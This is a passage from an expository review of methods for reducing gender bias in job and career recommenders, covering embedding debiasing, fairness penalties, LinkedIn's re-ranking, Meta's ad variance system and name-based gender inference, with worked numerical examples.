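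The benefit may also depend on the language. Malt, a French platform for freelancers, created 669 pairs of synthetic profiles that differ only in gendered wording. In *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) used eleven embedding models to rank these profiles for clients' projects. In English and Dutch, changing the wording moved a profile by less than one place on average. In French, Spanish and German, it moved profiles by 80 places or more, though these shifts were mostly far below the positions a client would look at. The largest average shift for any model was 525 places, in French, and that model almost always favored the masculine version.

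These results do not transfer directly to job recommenders. If feminine wording lowers a woman's score for every project by the same amount, she falls behind men in a client's list, but the order of projects in her own list stays the same. Her recommendations change only if the wording affects her scores for some projects more than others.

### Counterfactual and synthetic records

A developer can add records instead of removing information. Counterfactual augmentation copies every training record, changes the gender in the copy and keeps the outcome, so every male engineer in the data has an otherwise identical female counterpart. In the invented population, this produces 200 women and 200 men, with 40 engineers in each group.

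However, the page is still a proxy for gender. After the copying, 14% of both the women and the men who like the page are engineers, compared with 26% of both the women and the men who do not. A model trained on these data learns to ignore gender and use the page, so it recommends engineering to the same 20 women and 80 men as before. The copying therefore has the same effect as deleting the gender field. To do better, the developer would also have to change everything that gender influences, which requires knowing which pages a woman would have liked if she had been a man.

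Causal models are meant to supply that knowledge. In *Causal Synthetic Data Generation in Recruitment*, Iommi, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025) built a generator of artificial CVs and job offers in which gender affects only a person's preferred working hours. By default, 24% of men and 59% of other candidates want part-time work, while 87% of the jobs are full-time. A fixed formula scores candidates on education, experience, skills and hours, so men rank higher. Because gender affects the score only through hours, the gap necessarily disappears if the generator gives both groups the same preferences or if the formula ignores hours.

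The simulation ranks candidates without training a model, but the idea could be useful for job recommenders. A recommender trained on the evened-out records would have no basis for predicting that a woman wants part-time work, but it could still recommend part-time jobs to anyone who asked for them. In real data, gender is related to far more than hours, and each additional relationship requires another assumption about cause and effect.

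Synthetic CVs modelled on real ones do not remove bias by themselves. In *Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools*, Saldivar, Gatzioura and Castillo (2025) produced 1,730 CVs from donated ones and acknowledge that their generator copies any bias in its source. To protect donors' identities, they also required at least 20 real CVs for each combination of characteristics. The final set covers six mostly office-based sectors and leaves out construction and personal services. Only 270 of the CVs were generated by gender. Because combinations such as women in construction are rare in real data, they are missing from the synthetic set, even though they are the ones a developer would most want to add.

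Training on synthetic records can improve a model's ability to match people with work. Jouanneau and colleagues trained an embedding model on their synthetic profiles and tested it on real interactions at Malt. Its NDCG over the top ten rose from 0.42 to 0.54, compared with 0.57 after training on the same amount of real data. They did not test whether this training reduces gender gaps.

### Subtracting a gender direction

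Other methods leave the records alone and change the embeddings. Linear projection assumes that women's and men's embeddings differ along one direction, and removes each person's position along it. If m_w is the average embedding of the women and m_m that of the men, the bias direction is

b = (m_w − m_m) / ‖m_w − m_m‖

where ‖ ‖ stands for length, so b has length 1. The corrected embedding of a user u is

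u′ = u − (u · b) b

Suppose women's embeddings average (0.7, 0.6) and men's average (0.1, −0.2). The difference is (0.6, 0.8), which already has length 1, so b = (0.6, 0.8). For a woman with the embedding (1.0, 0.5), u · b is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0. Subtracting 1.0 × (0.6, 0.8) gives her a new embedding of (0.4, −0.3). The same operation moves both group averages to (0.16, −0.12).

After this projection, a recommender that scores jobs by multiplying user and job embeddings gives women and men the same average score for every job. Islam and colleagues use the projection as one step in their method.

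Two groups with the same average score can still get different recommendations. Suppose that, after the projection, half of the women score −1 for a job and half score +1, while every man scores 0. Both groups average 0. If a competing job scores 0.5 for everyone, half of the women and none of the men see the first job. Anyone who knows the pattern can also identify gender perfectly, since only men score 0. Such traces of gender are called non-linear because they lie in the score's distance from zero, not in whether it is higher or lower. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) point out in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* that equal group averages are a condition for removing linear traces only.

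Parasurama and Sedoc tested a related projection on their résumés, and the AUC for predicting gender fell only from 0.68 to 0.67. They used ready-made word embeddings from which other researchers had removed a gender direction. That direction describes words in general, not the difference between these men's and women's résumés. Their classifier could use only linear traces of gender, and a projection based on the résumés' averages would have removed almost all of them. The result is therefore evidence against using ready-made debiased embeddings more than evidence against projection.

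### Training against an adversary

Adversarial debiasing can also target non-linear traces. Rus and colleagues used three neural networks:

- The generator turns the original embedding of a CV, which has 300 numbers, into a new one of the same length.
- The classifier uses the new embedding to predict which of 21 industry groups the job seeker is interested in.
- The adversary uses the new embedding to predict the job seeker's gender.

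The adversary learns to predict gender as well as it can. The generator learns to make the classifier succeed and the adversary fail. Rus and colleagues write the joint loss as

L = α L_cla + β L_adv

where L_cla and L_adv are the errors of the classifier and the adversary, and α and β set their importance. They explain that training should make the adversary's error large, so the generator in effect minimises α L_cla − β L_adv. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys achieve this with a "gradient reversal layer", which passes the embedding to the adversary unchanged but reverses the sign of the correction that comes back to the generator.

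For example, suppose L_cla is 0.30 and L_adv is 0.40, and hiding more of the gender information would raise L_cla to 0.40 and L_adv to 0.65. With α and β both set to 1, as in the Dutch study, this change would lower the generator's objective from −0.10 to −0.25, so the generator would make it. With α still at 1 but β at 0.2, the change would raise the objective from 0.22 to 0.27, so the generator would not make it. The choice of β therefore determines how much useful information the system loses.

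Success against one adversary does not prove that all gender information has been removed. The generator learns to defeat one network of a particular size, and another network may find clues that the first missed. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) note in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that classifiers trained afterwards can often still recover the attribute, and that adversarial training can be unstable. Because of this instability, Rus and colleagues averaged their results over five training runs.

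The adversary may also be less effective than removing gendered words from the text. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys compared the two on their synthetic CVs, training on scores that were deliberately biased against women. Because they also had the unbiased scores, they could check how many of the truly best 100 candidates each system found. The systems found a larger share of the men in this group than of the women. Averaged over the nine embedding models, the gap was 54 percentage points with no correction, 31 with the adversary, 16 with gendered words removed and 19 with both. Adding the adversary to the cleaned text narrowed the gap for five models and widened it for four. The task was to rank applicants rather than recommend jobs, and the clues to gender in real CVs are messier.

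### The pay gap in the Dutch matches

To test pay, Rus and colleagues used 4,827 CVs from women, 5,173 CVs from men, and 23,501 vacancies with salary information, from June 2020 to June 2021. They matched each CV to the vacancy with the closest embedding.

| | Original embeddings | Gendered words replaced | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for gender | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Accuracy for gender | 86% | 85% | 82% |
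| True positive rate for industry | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Mean hourly pay, women's matches | €25.28 | €25.19 | €27.06 |
| Mean hourly pay, men's matches | €26.09 | €26.14 | €27.15 |
| Mean pay gap per year | €1,680 | €1,900 | €180 |
| Median pay gap per hour | €0.22 | €0.67 | €0.33 |

The adversarial method cut the mean gap by 89%, to 180 euros a year. The remaining gap is not statistically significant, but the spread of pay implies a margin of error of roughly 800 euros, so the true gap could still be several hundred euros. The median gap grew by half, from 22 to 33 cents an hour, which suggests that the improvement came mainly from the better-paid matches. The gap shrank in 16 of the 21 industry groups, including law, where it fell from 3.90 euros an hour to 0.19. It widened in the other five. In automation and internet work, women's matches had paid 24 cents an hour less than men's and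 now paid 1.50 euros more.

A classifier could still identify gender correctly for 82% of people from the adversarial embeddings, only four percentage points fewer than before. The pay gap can therefore nearly disappear even when the embeddings still contain most of the gender information.

The loss of useful information was larger than the drop in accuracy suggests. Accuracy in predicting industry groups fell only from 0.90 to 0.89, but most people belong to few of the 21 groups, so a classifier can usually be right by assigning hardly anyone to a group. The true positive rate, the share of people's actual groups that the classifier identifies, fell from 0.37 to 0.21 overall and from 0.45 to 0.09 for law. The gap between the rates at which the classifier assigned women and men to industries also shrank by 21%, but the lower true positive rate weakens this result, because the gap can't be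 large if the classifier assigns hardly anyone to an industry.

A similar doubt applies to pay. If a system matched CVs to vacancies at random, women's and men's matches would pay the same on average but be useless. The adversarial matches were not random, since industry and gender both remained partly predictable. But the mean pay of matches rose by 1.78 euros an hour for women and 1.06 for men, although nobody's qualifications had changed. Rus and colleagues welcome the increase, but it could equally mean that the matches had become less closely tied to people's qualifications. The researchers had no data to test the quality of the recommendations, and they expect that recall would fall.

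The study shows that changing the embeddings can change which salaries appear beside a man's or a woman's CV. Despite the paper's title, it did not measure anyone's wages, because nobody applied for these jobs or was hired for them. Bied and colleagues have since tried adversarial training on MUSE, where records of actual hires allow any loss of accuracy to be measured.

### Newer ways to erase gender

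Recent methods try to remove non-linear traces of gender without relying on an adversary. Saillenfest and Lemberger's method, LEOPARD, is still a projection, but it can remove many directions at once. It chooses them to match the whole distributions of women's and men's embeddings, not just their averages. The developer decides how many dimensions to keep.

Saillenfest and Lemberger tested the method on Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 real online biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 occupations. Keeping fewer dimensions removes more gender information, but also more of all the other information. They say that no number of dimensions is best for every purpose, and report that the method can make classifiers fairer with a moderate loss of performance.

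Simai and colleagues use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an embedding and then reconstructs it. The encoder produces a compressed version without gender, and the decoder rebuilds the original from that version and the person's gender. Training penalises reconstruction errors and any statistical dependence between the compressed version and gender. Since the decoder receives gender separately, the compressed version needs to hold only the other information in the embedding. On the Bias in Bios dataset, they report a better trade-off between hiding gender and predicting occupation than any competing method.

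Developers need to check how any such method affects the recommendations themselves, because measures of bias in embeddings can be unreliable. In *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, Yadav (2026) measured how similar women's and men's biographies were within each occupation. One kind of additional training seemed to make embeddings much more biased, but the difference became unstable and sometimes reversed when Yadav first subtracted the overall average from every embedding or removed the largest components.

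If erasure is complete, so that nothing about gender can be inferred from an embedding, then any list computed from that embedding alone recommends each job to women and men at the same rate. Complete erasure therefore enforces demographic parity and is open to the same objections. For example, if more women than men ask for part-time work, the embedding can't fully record those requests.

Simai and colleagues prove that their method can remove gender and keep everything else, but the proof assumes that gender is independent of the other information worth keeping. They call this assumption idealised, and in a segregated labour market it is false. Suppose an embedding of the invented population recorded only whether each person is an engineer. Guessing "man" for the 40 engineers and "woman" for the other 160 people would be right for 30 men and 90 women, or 60% of the population. No method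 can reduce this accuracy to 50%, the level of random guessing, without losing some information about who is an engineer.

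## Penalising gender gaps during training

A developer can leave the data alone and change what training rewards. Training normally minimises prediction error and nothing else. A fairness penalty is an extra term that grows with the measured gender gap:

total = prediction loss + λ × gender gap

The developer chooses the weight λ (lambda). At zero, the gap has no effect on training. A higher weight puts more emphasis on reducing the gap, which can increase prediction error.

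We can illustrate the exchange rate with the invented population and the model whose only input is gender. The gap is men's engineering score minus women's, written as a fraction (so 20 points is 0.20).

| λ | Women's score | Men's score | Gap | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 93.6 |
| 20 | 12.1% | 26.1% | 14.0 points | 94.2 |
| 40 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 7.8 points | 96.1 |
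| 63 or more | 20% | 20% | 0 | 100.1 |

Closing the first 6 points of the gap adds 0.6 to the loss, while closing the last 7.8 points adds 4.0. But if a competing occupation scores 20% for everyone, the system still recommends engineering to every man and no woman at a λ of 40. The penalty has cut the gap in scores by more than half without changing anyone's list. Scores in a real system vary much more within each gender, so some lists would change sooner, but a penalty on scores does not directly control which recommendations people see.

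### The first penalties

Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, penalised the mutual information between a model's predictions and gender. This measures how much one reveals about the other, and is zero if they are unrelated. They tested the method on 16,281 census records, predicting whether each person had a high income. About 30% of the men and 11% of the women did.

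| Weight of the penalty | Accuracy | Gap in predicted high incomes |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, gender field deleted | 85.0% | 18.4 points |
| 5 | 84.2% | 14.3 points |
| 15 | 80.1% | 5.0 points |
| 30 | 76.9% | 1.0 point |

The result in the last row is worse than it looks, because predicting a low income for everyone in these records, about a third of whom were women, would have been right about 76% of the time and produced no gap. An older method closed the gap with 81.3% accuracy. It adjusts the model's estimate of how income and gender are related until the gap disappears. Kamishima and colleagues acknowledge that it removed the bias more efficiently than their penalty did. They also found, on artificial data, that results became unstable at penalty weights above 200, because training could get stuck in many different solutions.

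The same researchers later applied the idea to recommendation, and *Recommendation Independence* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2018) gives job matching as a use for it. Their earlier penalties matched only the average scores of the groups, while the newer ones also match the variance. This matters because, as shown earlier, two groups with the same average score can still get different recommendations.

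Yao and Huang added each of their unfairness measures in turn as a penalty to a collaborative filtering model, with a weight of 1. On their simulated course ratings, penalising value unfairness lowered it from 0.649 to 0.245 and lowered prediction error from 0.317 to 0.130. Penalising non-parity instead narrowed the gap in average scores from 0.362 to 0.251 but raised value unfairness to 0.697. A developer therefore has to decide which gap matters before choosing a penalty.

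The gains were much smaller on real film ratings. Penalising value unfairness lowered it only from 0.234 to 0.223, with error practically unchanged. Career data are especially sparse, and Yao and Huang warn that when ratings are very sparse, a gap that closes on the training data may not close on new data.

### Neural fair collaborative filtering

In *Debiasing Career Recommendations with Neural Fair Collaborative Filtering*, Islam, Keya and colleagues (2021) deal with the shortage of career data by first training on more plentiful data. Their method, which they first described in 2020, has three steps.

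1. Pre-training: a neural network learns to predict which Facebook pages people like, or which films they rate. It gives each user and each page or film an embedding of 128 numbers, joins the two and passes them through four layers to get a score. The Facebook data contain 5.4 million likes from 29,081 users, an average of 185 each.
2. Projection: the researchers subtract the gender direction from every user's embedding, as described in the preceding section.
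3. Fine-tuning: the same network learns to predict occupations or college majors, with a fairness penalty. The user embeddings stay fixed, so training can't put the gender direction back into them. The embeddings of the occupations start from random numbers, and the network's layers start from their pre-trained values.

The projection addresses gender information that comes from likes, and the penalty addresses segregation in the occupations themselves. Fine-tuning minimises

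prediction loss + λ × max(0, mean ε − target)

where mean ε is the average of the occupations' ε values, based on scores.

The target determines what the method treats as unfair. With a target of zero, any difference between women's and men's scores adds to the penalty, so training pushes toward parity. If the target is instead set to the ε of the training data, the penalty applies only when the model exaggerates the gender gap already in that data. Islam and colleagues say this amounts to presuming that the existing gap is legitimate.

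For engineering in the invented population, ε is 1.10 in the data and 0.36 in the scores of the model that uses the page. If the target were the data's ε, the penalty on that model would be zero, even though it recommends engineering to 20 women and 80 men.

Islam and colleagues set the target to zero in their experiments. They accept that some of the difference in career choices may reflect legitimate preferences, but cite a US Department of Commerce report that also attributes women's scarcity in science and technology jobs to stereotypes and a lack of female role models. Choosing zero is a value judgment, and the method also works with a nonzero target.

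### Results for careers and majors

The researchers tested the method on two datasets. MovieLens has 4,920 users who declared one of 17 occupations, and the Facebook data have 13,362 users who declared one of 169 majors. They hid the occupations of 30% of the MovieLens users and the majors of 40% of the Facebook users, then checked how high the model ranked the hidden occupations and majors. The hit ratios below are for the top five careers and the top ten majors.

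| Steps used | Careers: hit ratio | Careers: ε | Majors: hit ratio | Majors: ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 | 0.244 | 0.402 | 0.785 |
| Pre-training | 0.667 | 0.188 | 0.559 | 0.376 |
| Pre-training and projection | 0.667 | 0.097 | 0.557 | 0.363 |
| Pre-training and penalty | 0.665 | 0.120 | 0.556 | 0.314 |
| All three | 0.670 | 0.083 | 0.551 | 0.302 |

Compared with pre-training alone, the two fairness steps lowered ε by 56% for careers and 20% for majors, and the hit ratios hardly changed. A typical career's average score had been about 21% higher for one gender than for the other, and this gap fell to about 9%. For majors, it fell from about 46% to 35%, which is still large.

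The loss of accuracy is small partly because of how the researchers chose the weight, λ. They tried several values on a separate part of the data and chose 0.1, which gave the fairest result while keeping NDCG within 2% of the uncorrected model's. The experiment therefore shows how much fairer the model can get with about a 2% loss of accuracy, but not how much accuracy it would lose if the gap were closed.

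For majors, most of the improvement came from pre-training, a step unrelated to gender. On its own, it cut ε from 0.785 to 0.376, more than five times the reduction from the projection and penalty together. It also raised the hit ratio by 16 percentage points. Islam and colleagues attribute this to less overfitting. For careers, pre-training helped less than the fairness steps did.

More data does not always have this effect. When the researchers pre-trained matrix factorisation, a simpler method that multiplies user and item embeddings, its ε rose from 0.130 to 0.285 for careers and from 0.661 to 0.875 for majors. They suggest that this method has too few parameters left to adjust during fine-tuning.

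The projection alone nearly halved ε for careers but barely changed it for majors, where the penalty produced most of the reduction. Using both gave the lowest ε in each dataset. Some of the differences are small, such as 0.302 against 0.314, and the researchers give no margins of error, so the case for combining the steps is weaker for majors than for careers.

### Comparison with simpler corrections

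Islam and colleagues also tested several simpler ways to reduce bias.

| Method | Careers: hit ratio | Careers: ε | Majors: hit ratio | Majors: ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, equal numbers of women and men | 0.443 | 0.144 | 0.315 | 0.442 |
| Matrix factorisation, equal numbers of women and men | 0.542 | 0.103 | 0.103 | 0.756 |
| Projection, then a simple classifier | 0.514 | 0.229 | 0.419 | 0.407 |
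| Matrix factorisation with a penalty on absolute unfairness | 0.588 | 0.096 | 0.163 | 0.629 |

Resampling by discarding users from the larger group reduced ε for the neural network compared with the same network without pre-training, but lowered the hit ratio by 13 percentage points for careers and 9 for majors. With matrix factorisation, resampling made ε worse for majors.

The projection baseline removed the gender direction from pre-trained embeddings, then used a separate classifier to predict the occupation. In both datasets, it had a lower hit ratio and a higher ε than the pre-trained network with no fairness correction. Removing a gender direction from the embeddings evidently does not guarantee fair suggestions if the classifier that uses them overfits.

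The full method beats all four baselines on both measures, but only the projection baseline also used pre-training. Much of the method's accuracy advantage over the other three therefore comes from pre-training and not from a better way of correcting for gender. A fairer comparison would have included a baseline that combined the pre-trained network with resampling.

### Who was offered computer science

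Islam and colleagues also looked at each user's top suggestion. In the Facebook data, women were 27% of the computer science students and 48% of the users who got computer science as their top suggestion from the full method. In MovieLens, women were 97% of the homemakers and 50% of the users who got homemaking as their top suggestion from the same method.

A 50% share is not parity in either dataset, because neither has equal numbers of women and men. About 62% of the Facebook users with a declared major are women, so if the system suggested computer science to women and men at the same rate, women would be about 62% of those who got it. Their actual share was 48%, which means they got the suggestion at roughly 56% of men's rate. This is a clear improvement on the data, where women studied the subject at about 22% of men's rate. In MovieLens, only 28% of the users are women, so a 50% share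 means that women were still about 2.6 times as likely as men to get homemaking as their top suggestion.

A share also doesn't show how many people got the suggestion. The researchers list the ten majors that each system suggested most often to each gender. For the network without pre-training or correction, the men's list included computer science, medicine, law and finance, the women's list included nursing, cosmetology and elementary education, and only psychology was on both. With the full method, eight of the ten majors were the same for both genders, including psychology, English literature, music and nursing. Computer science, medicine, law and finance were on neither list.

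So the lists became similar partly because men stopped getting these suggestions, not because women started to. That does little for the goal of getting more women into computing. The comparison also combines the effects of pre-training and the fairness steps, so it doesn't show which caused the change.

### From declared occupations to real jobs

These experiments only loosely resemble job recommendation. In MovieLens, a "hit" means the model correctly predicted the occupation of someone who rates films. The data do not show whether the person liked the work, had looked for other work or would have taken a suggestion. The models also do not use qualifications, location or pay, so the results provide little evidence about whether people could get the jobs suggested to them.

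The lists of options are also short. Five suggestions from 17 careers would include the right one 29% of the time by chance. For majors, the researchers ranked the correct answer against 100 randomly chosen alternatives, so ten suggestions would include it about 10% of the time by chance. The full method does far better, at 67% for careers and 55% for majors. But the five careers it suggested most often, which included student and executive, were the same for women and men. The researchers did not test the simple alternative of showing everyone the five most common careers, which would give an ε of zero and still score some hits.

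A short list of options also makes ε easier to calculate, because each occupation has many users, whereas most vacancies end in a single hire. As the list grows, though, averaging ε across options can hide a large gap in one of them. If a model scores one major ten times as high for men as for women, that major's ε is 2.30, but it adds only 0.014 to an average over 169 majors.

The method treats gender as binary. Islam and colleagues say its main limitation is that they designed and tested it for a single characteristic. The penalty extends easily to combinations such as gender and race, but it is not clear how to find one bias direction for several characteristics at once. They suggest adding an adversary during fine-tuning. Developers also need to know users' gender for training, but afterwards they can subtract the same direction from a new user's embedding without knowing that person's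 gender.

### Later work

Recent research treats penalties as a standard technique and tries to fix its weaknesses. Because λ is set before training, a developer who wants a different balance has to retrain the model. *Post-Training Fairness Control* (2026), which cites neural fair collaborative filtering, proposes training a recommender once and adjusting its fairness afterwards. *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026) uses penalties as its representative example of fairness-aware training and examines whether such models withstand deliberate attacks on their fairness.

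*Hidden Disparities in Ranking* (2026) is closer to job recommendation because it studies ranked job offers. It criticises earlier work, including Yao and Huang's, for comparing groups only on total usefulness across all offers, which can hide gaps in particular job categories. The criticism applies less directly to Yao and Huang's error measures, which compare the groups on each item before averaging.

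Other results give reason to doubt that fairness can usually be improved with as little loss of accuracy as Islam and colleagues found. *Improving Recommendation Fairness without Sensitive Attributes Using Multi-Persona LLMs* (2025) includes a test on MovieLens that reverses the task, recommending films while hiding users' occupations. Several existing methods matched the paper's new method on fairness only with a substantial loss of accuracy. Another, ComFair, lowered recall@20 from 0.236 to 0.209, while the AUC of a classifier predicting occupation fell only from 0.662 to 0.658. Hiding occupations from a film recommender is a different problem from closing a gender gap in careers, but on the same dataset ComFair lost 12% of recall for almost no gain in fairness.

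## Re-ranking the results, and the gender data this needs

Re-ranking leaves the trained model unchanged. After the model scores the options, a separate program reorders them to meet a fairness condition while keeping high scores near the top. This works with any model, because the program needs only the scores and, in most versions, each person's gender. The main practical obstacle is that many platforms don't know their users' gender.

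LinkedIn built the best-documented system of this kind. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, argue for correcting the list last because business rules applied after the model has run could undo an earlier correction. Platforms often apply such rules, for example to remove candidates who already work at the recruiter's company. One drawback is that re-ranking takes longer as the initial list grows (*The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation*, 2026).

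### LinkedIn's talent search

LinkedIn's talent search ranks people for recruiters. For each search, the system counts the women and men who match the recruiter's criteria and uses their shares as targets. If p is the target share of women, the number of women among the first k candidates should satisfy

⌊p × k⌋ ≤ women in the top k ≤ ⌈p × k⌉

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and ⌈ ⌉ rounding up. The same rule applies to men. With a target of 40%, the first three candidates should include at least one woman and at most two.

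DetGreedy, the algorithm LinkedIn deployed, fills the list from the top. If a gender is about to fall below its minimum, the algorithm takes the highest-scoring remaining candidate of that gender. Otherwise it takes the highest-scoring remaining candidate whose gender has not reached its maximum. The table shows an invented search with a 40% target for women.

| Place | By score alone | After re-ranking | Minimum number of women so far |
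|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man, 0.95 | Man, 0.95 | 0 |
| 2 | Man, 0.93 | Man, 0.93 | 0 |
| 3 | Man, 0.91 | Woman, 0.87 | 1 |
| 4 | Man, 0.89 | Man, 0.91 | 1 |
| 5 | Woman, 0.87 | Woman, 0.81 | 2 |
| 6 | Man, 0.86 | Man, 0.89 | 2 |
| 7 | Man, 0.84 | Man, 0.86 | 2 |
| 8 | Man, 0.82 | Woman, 0.78 | 3 |
| 9 | Woman, 0.81 | Man, 0.84 | 3 |
| 10 | Man, 0.80 | Woman, 0.74 | 4 |

The highest-ranked woman moves from fifth place to third, and women hold four of the top ten places instead of two. Two men drop out of the top ten, and the average score falls from 0.868 to 0.858.

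The choice of target determines which kind of fairness the system enforces. Geyik and colleagues treat everyone who matches the search as qualified, so their targets roughly correspond to equal opportunity. Basing the targets on the shares among all members would give demographic parity. If the recruiter's criteria exclude more women than men, LinkedIn's target reproduces that imbalance in the list.

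LinkedIn tested the method for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, showing re-ranked lists to a randomly chosen half. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. Neither the number of messages recruiters sent nor the number that got a positive reply changed significantly. LinkedIn then extended the method to all users of its recruiting product. The published results don't break the messages down by gender, so they don't show whether recruiters contacted more women.

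Geyik and colleagues also report skew, the logarithm of the ratio of a gender's share of the list to its target share. For the worse-represented gender in the top 100, average skew improved from −0.259 to −0.011. They define skew with natural logarithms, which would mean a rise from about 77% of the target to 99%. But in their worked example, the logarithm of 0.5 is −0.3, which is true only in base 10. If the test results also use base 10, the rise was from about 55% to 97%.

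An outside audit, *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2025), found a weaker effect near the top of the list. In spring 2025, the researchers ran searches modelled on real job ads. In nearly every search, women made up a smaller share of the first 25 candidates than of the full list. The gap almost disappeared by about the 75th to 100th place. When the researchers repeated searches on later days, women were also about 7 percentage points more likely than men to have dropped out of the top 25 or top 50.

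Some of the shortfall at the top may come from the re-ranking rule, which rounds down. In the example, one of the first four candidates after re-ranking is a woman, or 25% against a target of 40%. But rounding leaves a group less than one place short, so it matters much less by the 25th candidate. The researchers also used a limited account that shows only people within three degrees of connection, and they inferred gender mostly from first names. The audit is good evidence that the top places are not fully representative, but it can't establish the cause.

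### Ranking jobs for one person

A job seeker's list contains jobs, so a target of 40% women can't apply to it. Parity has to hold across many users' lists. In the invented population, the system recommends engineering to 20 of the 100 women and 80 of the 100 men, a gap nobody could detect from one person's list.

A re-ranker could raise engineering's score for women and lower it for men until 50 women and 50 men see it. The recommendation would then reach 5 of the 10 female engineers, up from 2, and 15 of the 30 male engineers, down from 24. Alternatively, it could leave the men's lists alone and add engineering to 60 more women's lists. That would also achieve parity and reach 8 of the 10 female engineers and 24 of the 30 male ones. But it would push the competing occupation off those 60 lists, even though the model scores it higher for those women.

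Either approach requires the system to track who has seen each job. As with weighting the training data, a developer would probably have to group similar jobs first, because a single vacancy may have only a dozen viewers.

*Hidden Disparities in Ranking* proposes a method that works at this level. It measures how prominently a list displays the jobs a person went on to click or apply for, and requires the average to be equal for women and men within each job category. It does this by choosing among several rankers, each with a certain probability. Suppose that for managerial jobs, ranker A scores 0.40 for women and 0.60 for men, while ranker B scores 0.55 and 0.45. Using A a third of the time and B two thirds of the time gives both groups an average of 0.50.

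The method can also set a target level for each category, so it doesn't reach equality by making the lists worse for everyone. It needs gender labels to choose the probabilities, but not to rank jobs for a new user. Like equal opportunity, it relies on recorded outcomes, so a woman who never saw a managerial job does not count as poorly served.

### Meta's correction for ads

The largest deployed correction on the user side concerns ads. Meta settled a case with the US Department of Justice in 2022 and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it works. For each ad, the system compares the people who have seen it with the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting criteria:

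variance = ½ × (|eligible share of women − actual share of women| + |eligible share of men − actual share of men|)

Both shares count ad views, not people. If women make up half the eligible audience but get 30% of the views, the variance is ½ × (0.20 + 0.20) = 20%. Moving a fifth of all views from men to women would close the gap.

If an ad is reaching too few women, the system can raise the ad's bid in Meta's ad auction for a user whose embedding resembles those of women, which makes the ad more likely to win. The controller adjusts bids without receiving the user's gender, using only the embedding, which Meta's models learn from behavior, and a signal showing whether women have seen too few or too many of the ad's views so far. Meta updates that signal only after a batch of views and adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy.

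Meta introduced the system for American housing ads in January 2023 and extended it to employment and credit ads later that year, according to *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024). Timmaraju and colleagues report a significant improvement for housing ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) describes one of the settlement's targets, which required 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 views to have a gender variance below 10%. An ad whose eligible audience was half women could meet that limit if women accounted for 41% of its views.

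Job boards have reported much less. Monster told MIT Technology Review (2021) that it did not correct for bias in the way LinkedIn did. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (Kaya and Bogers, 2025) describes practical work on detecting and reducing bias in hiring algorithms as rare. No job board appears to have published a live test of re-ranking jobs by gender for its job seekers.

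### Guessing gender from first names

LinkedIn infers members' gender from their first names, and LinkedIn's *Language Matters* acknowledges that the resulting data leave out gender identities other than male and female. Outside auditors use similar methods. Behzad and colleagues looked up each name in American birth records and chose the gender more common for that name. They used commercial services for names not in the records, and 2.3% of candidates remained unlabelled. Two of the researchers also judged gender by hand for 5,700 profiles, using full names and any photographs, and agreed with the automatic label 95% of the time. They were guessing too, so their agreement doesn't fully establish that the labels are accurate.

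Even a small error rate hides part of a gap. Suppose that 5% of the women and 5% of the men in the invented population have the wrong label, whatever the system recommends to them. The 100 people with a female label are then 95 women, 20% of whom see engineering, and 5 men, 80% of whom do. Their combined rate is 23%, the rate for people with a male label is 77%, and the gap appears to be 54 points instead of 60. With groups of equal size and an error rate e in each,

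measured gap = true gap × (1 − 2e)

At an error rate of 12%, the gap would appear to be about 46 points. An auditor who knows the error rate, e, can recover the true gap by dividing the apparent gap by (1 − 2e).

Imana and colleagues prove a similar result for audits that compare two job ads. If the platform shows both ads to the same mix of people, label errors don't create a false difference. If there is a real difference, the errors make it look smaller, so a small audit may miss it. They propose correcting for this with error rates from a dataset where the true labels are known. They tested the correction in simulations with inferred race, but it would work for gender too. The proof assumes that delivery depends on people's true characteristics and not on whatever caused the wrong label.

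That assumption can fail when the label comes from the same behavior that the recommender uses. Suppose an auditor labels everyone who liked the page as a woman and everyone else as a man. These labels are wrong for 20% of people, so the formula predicts a measured gap of 36 points. But the recommender also relies on the page, so it recommends engineering to everyone labeled a man and no one labeled a woman. The measured gap is therefore 100 points, while the true gap is 60.

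Wrong labels also weaken the correction. In the ten-place example, suppose the man with a score of 0.89 is labelled as female and the target stays at 40%. He takes the first place reserved for a woman, and the first actual woman stays in fifth place, where she was before re-ranking. Mislabelled members of the higher-scoring group tend to take the reserved places first. *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (2021) simulated this problem with another of LinkedIn's algorithms. The lists became less fair as label errors increased, and when the labels were poor enough, re-ranking was not reliably better than leaving the list alone.

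### Criteo's shopping label

A platform can estimate users' gender without using their names, as the advertising company Criteo did for FairJob, a dataset it released (Vladimirova, Diemert and Pavone, 2024, *Fair Job*). The dataset contains 1,072,226 displays of job ads from a five-month campaign. Criteo assigned a gender to about 40% of the products in its system, based on the seller's description or the product category. It then labelled each user by the gender of most of the products they had looked at. Someone who mostly shops for a spouse may therefore be labelled with the spouse's gender.

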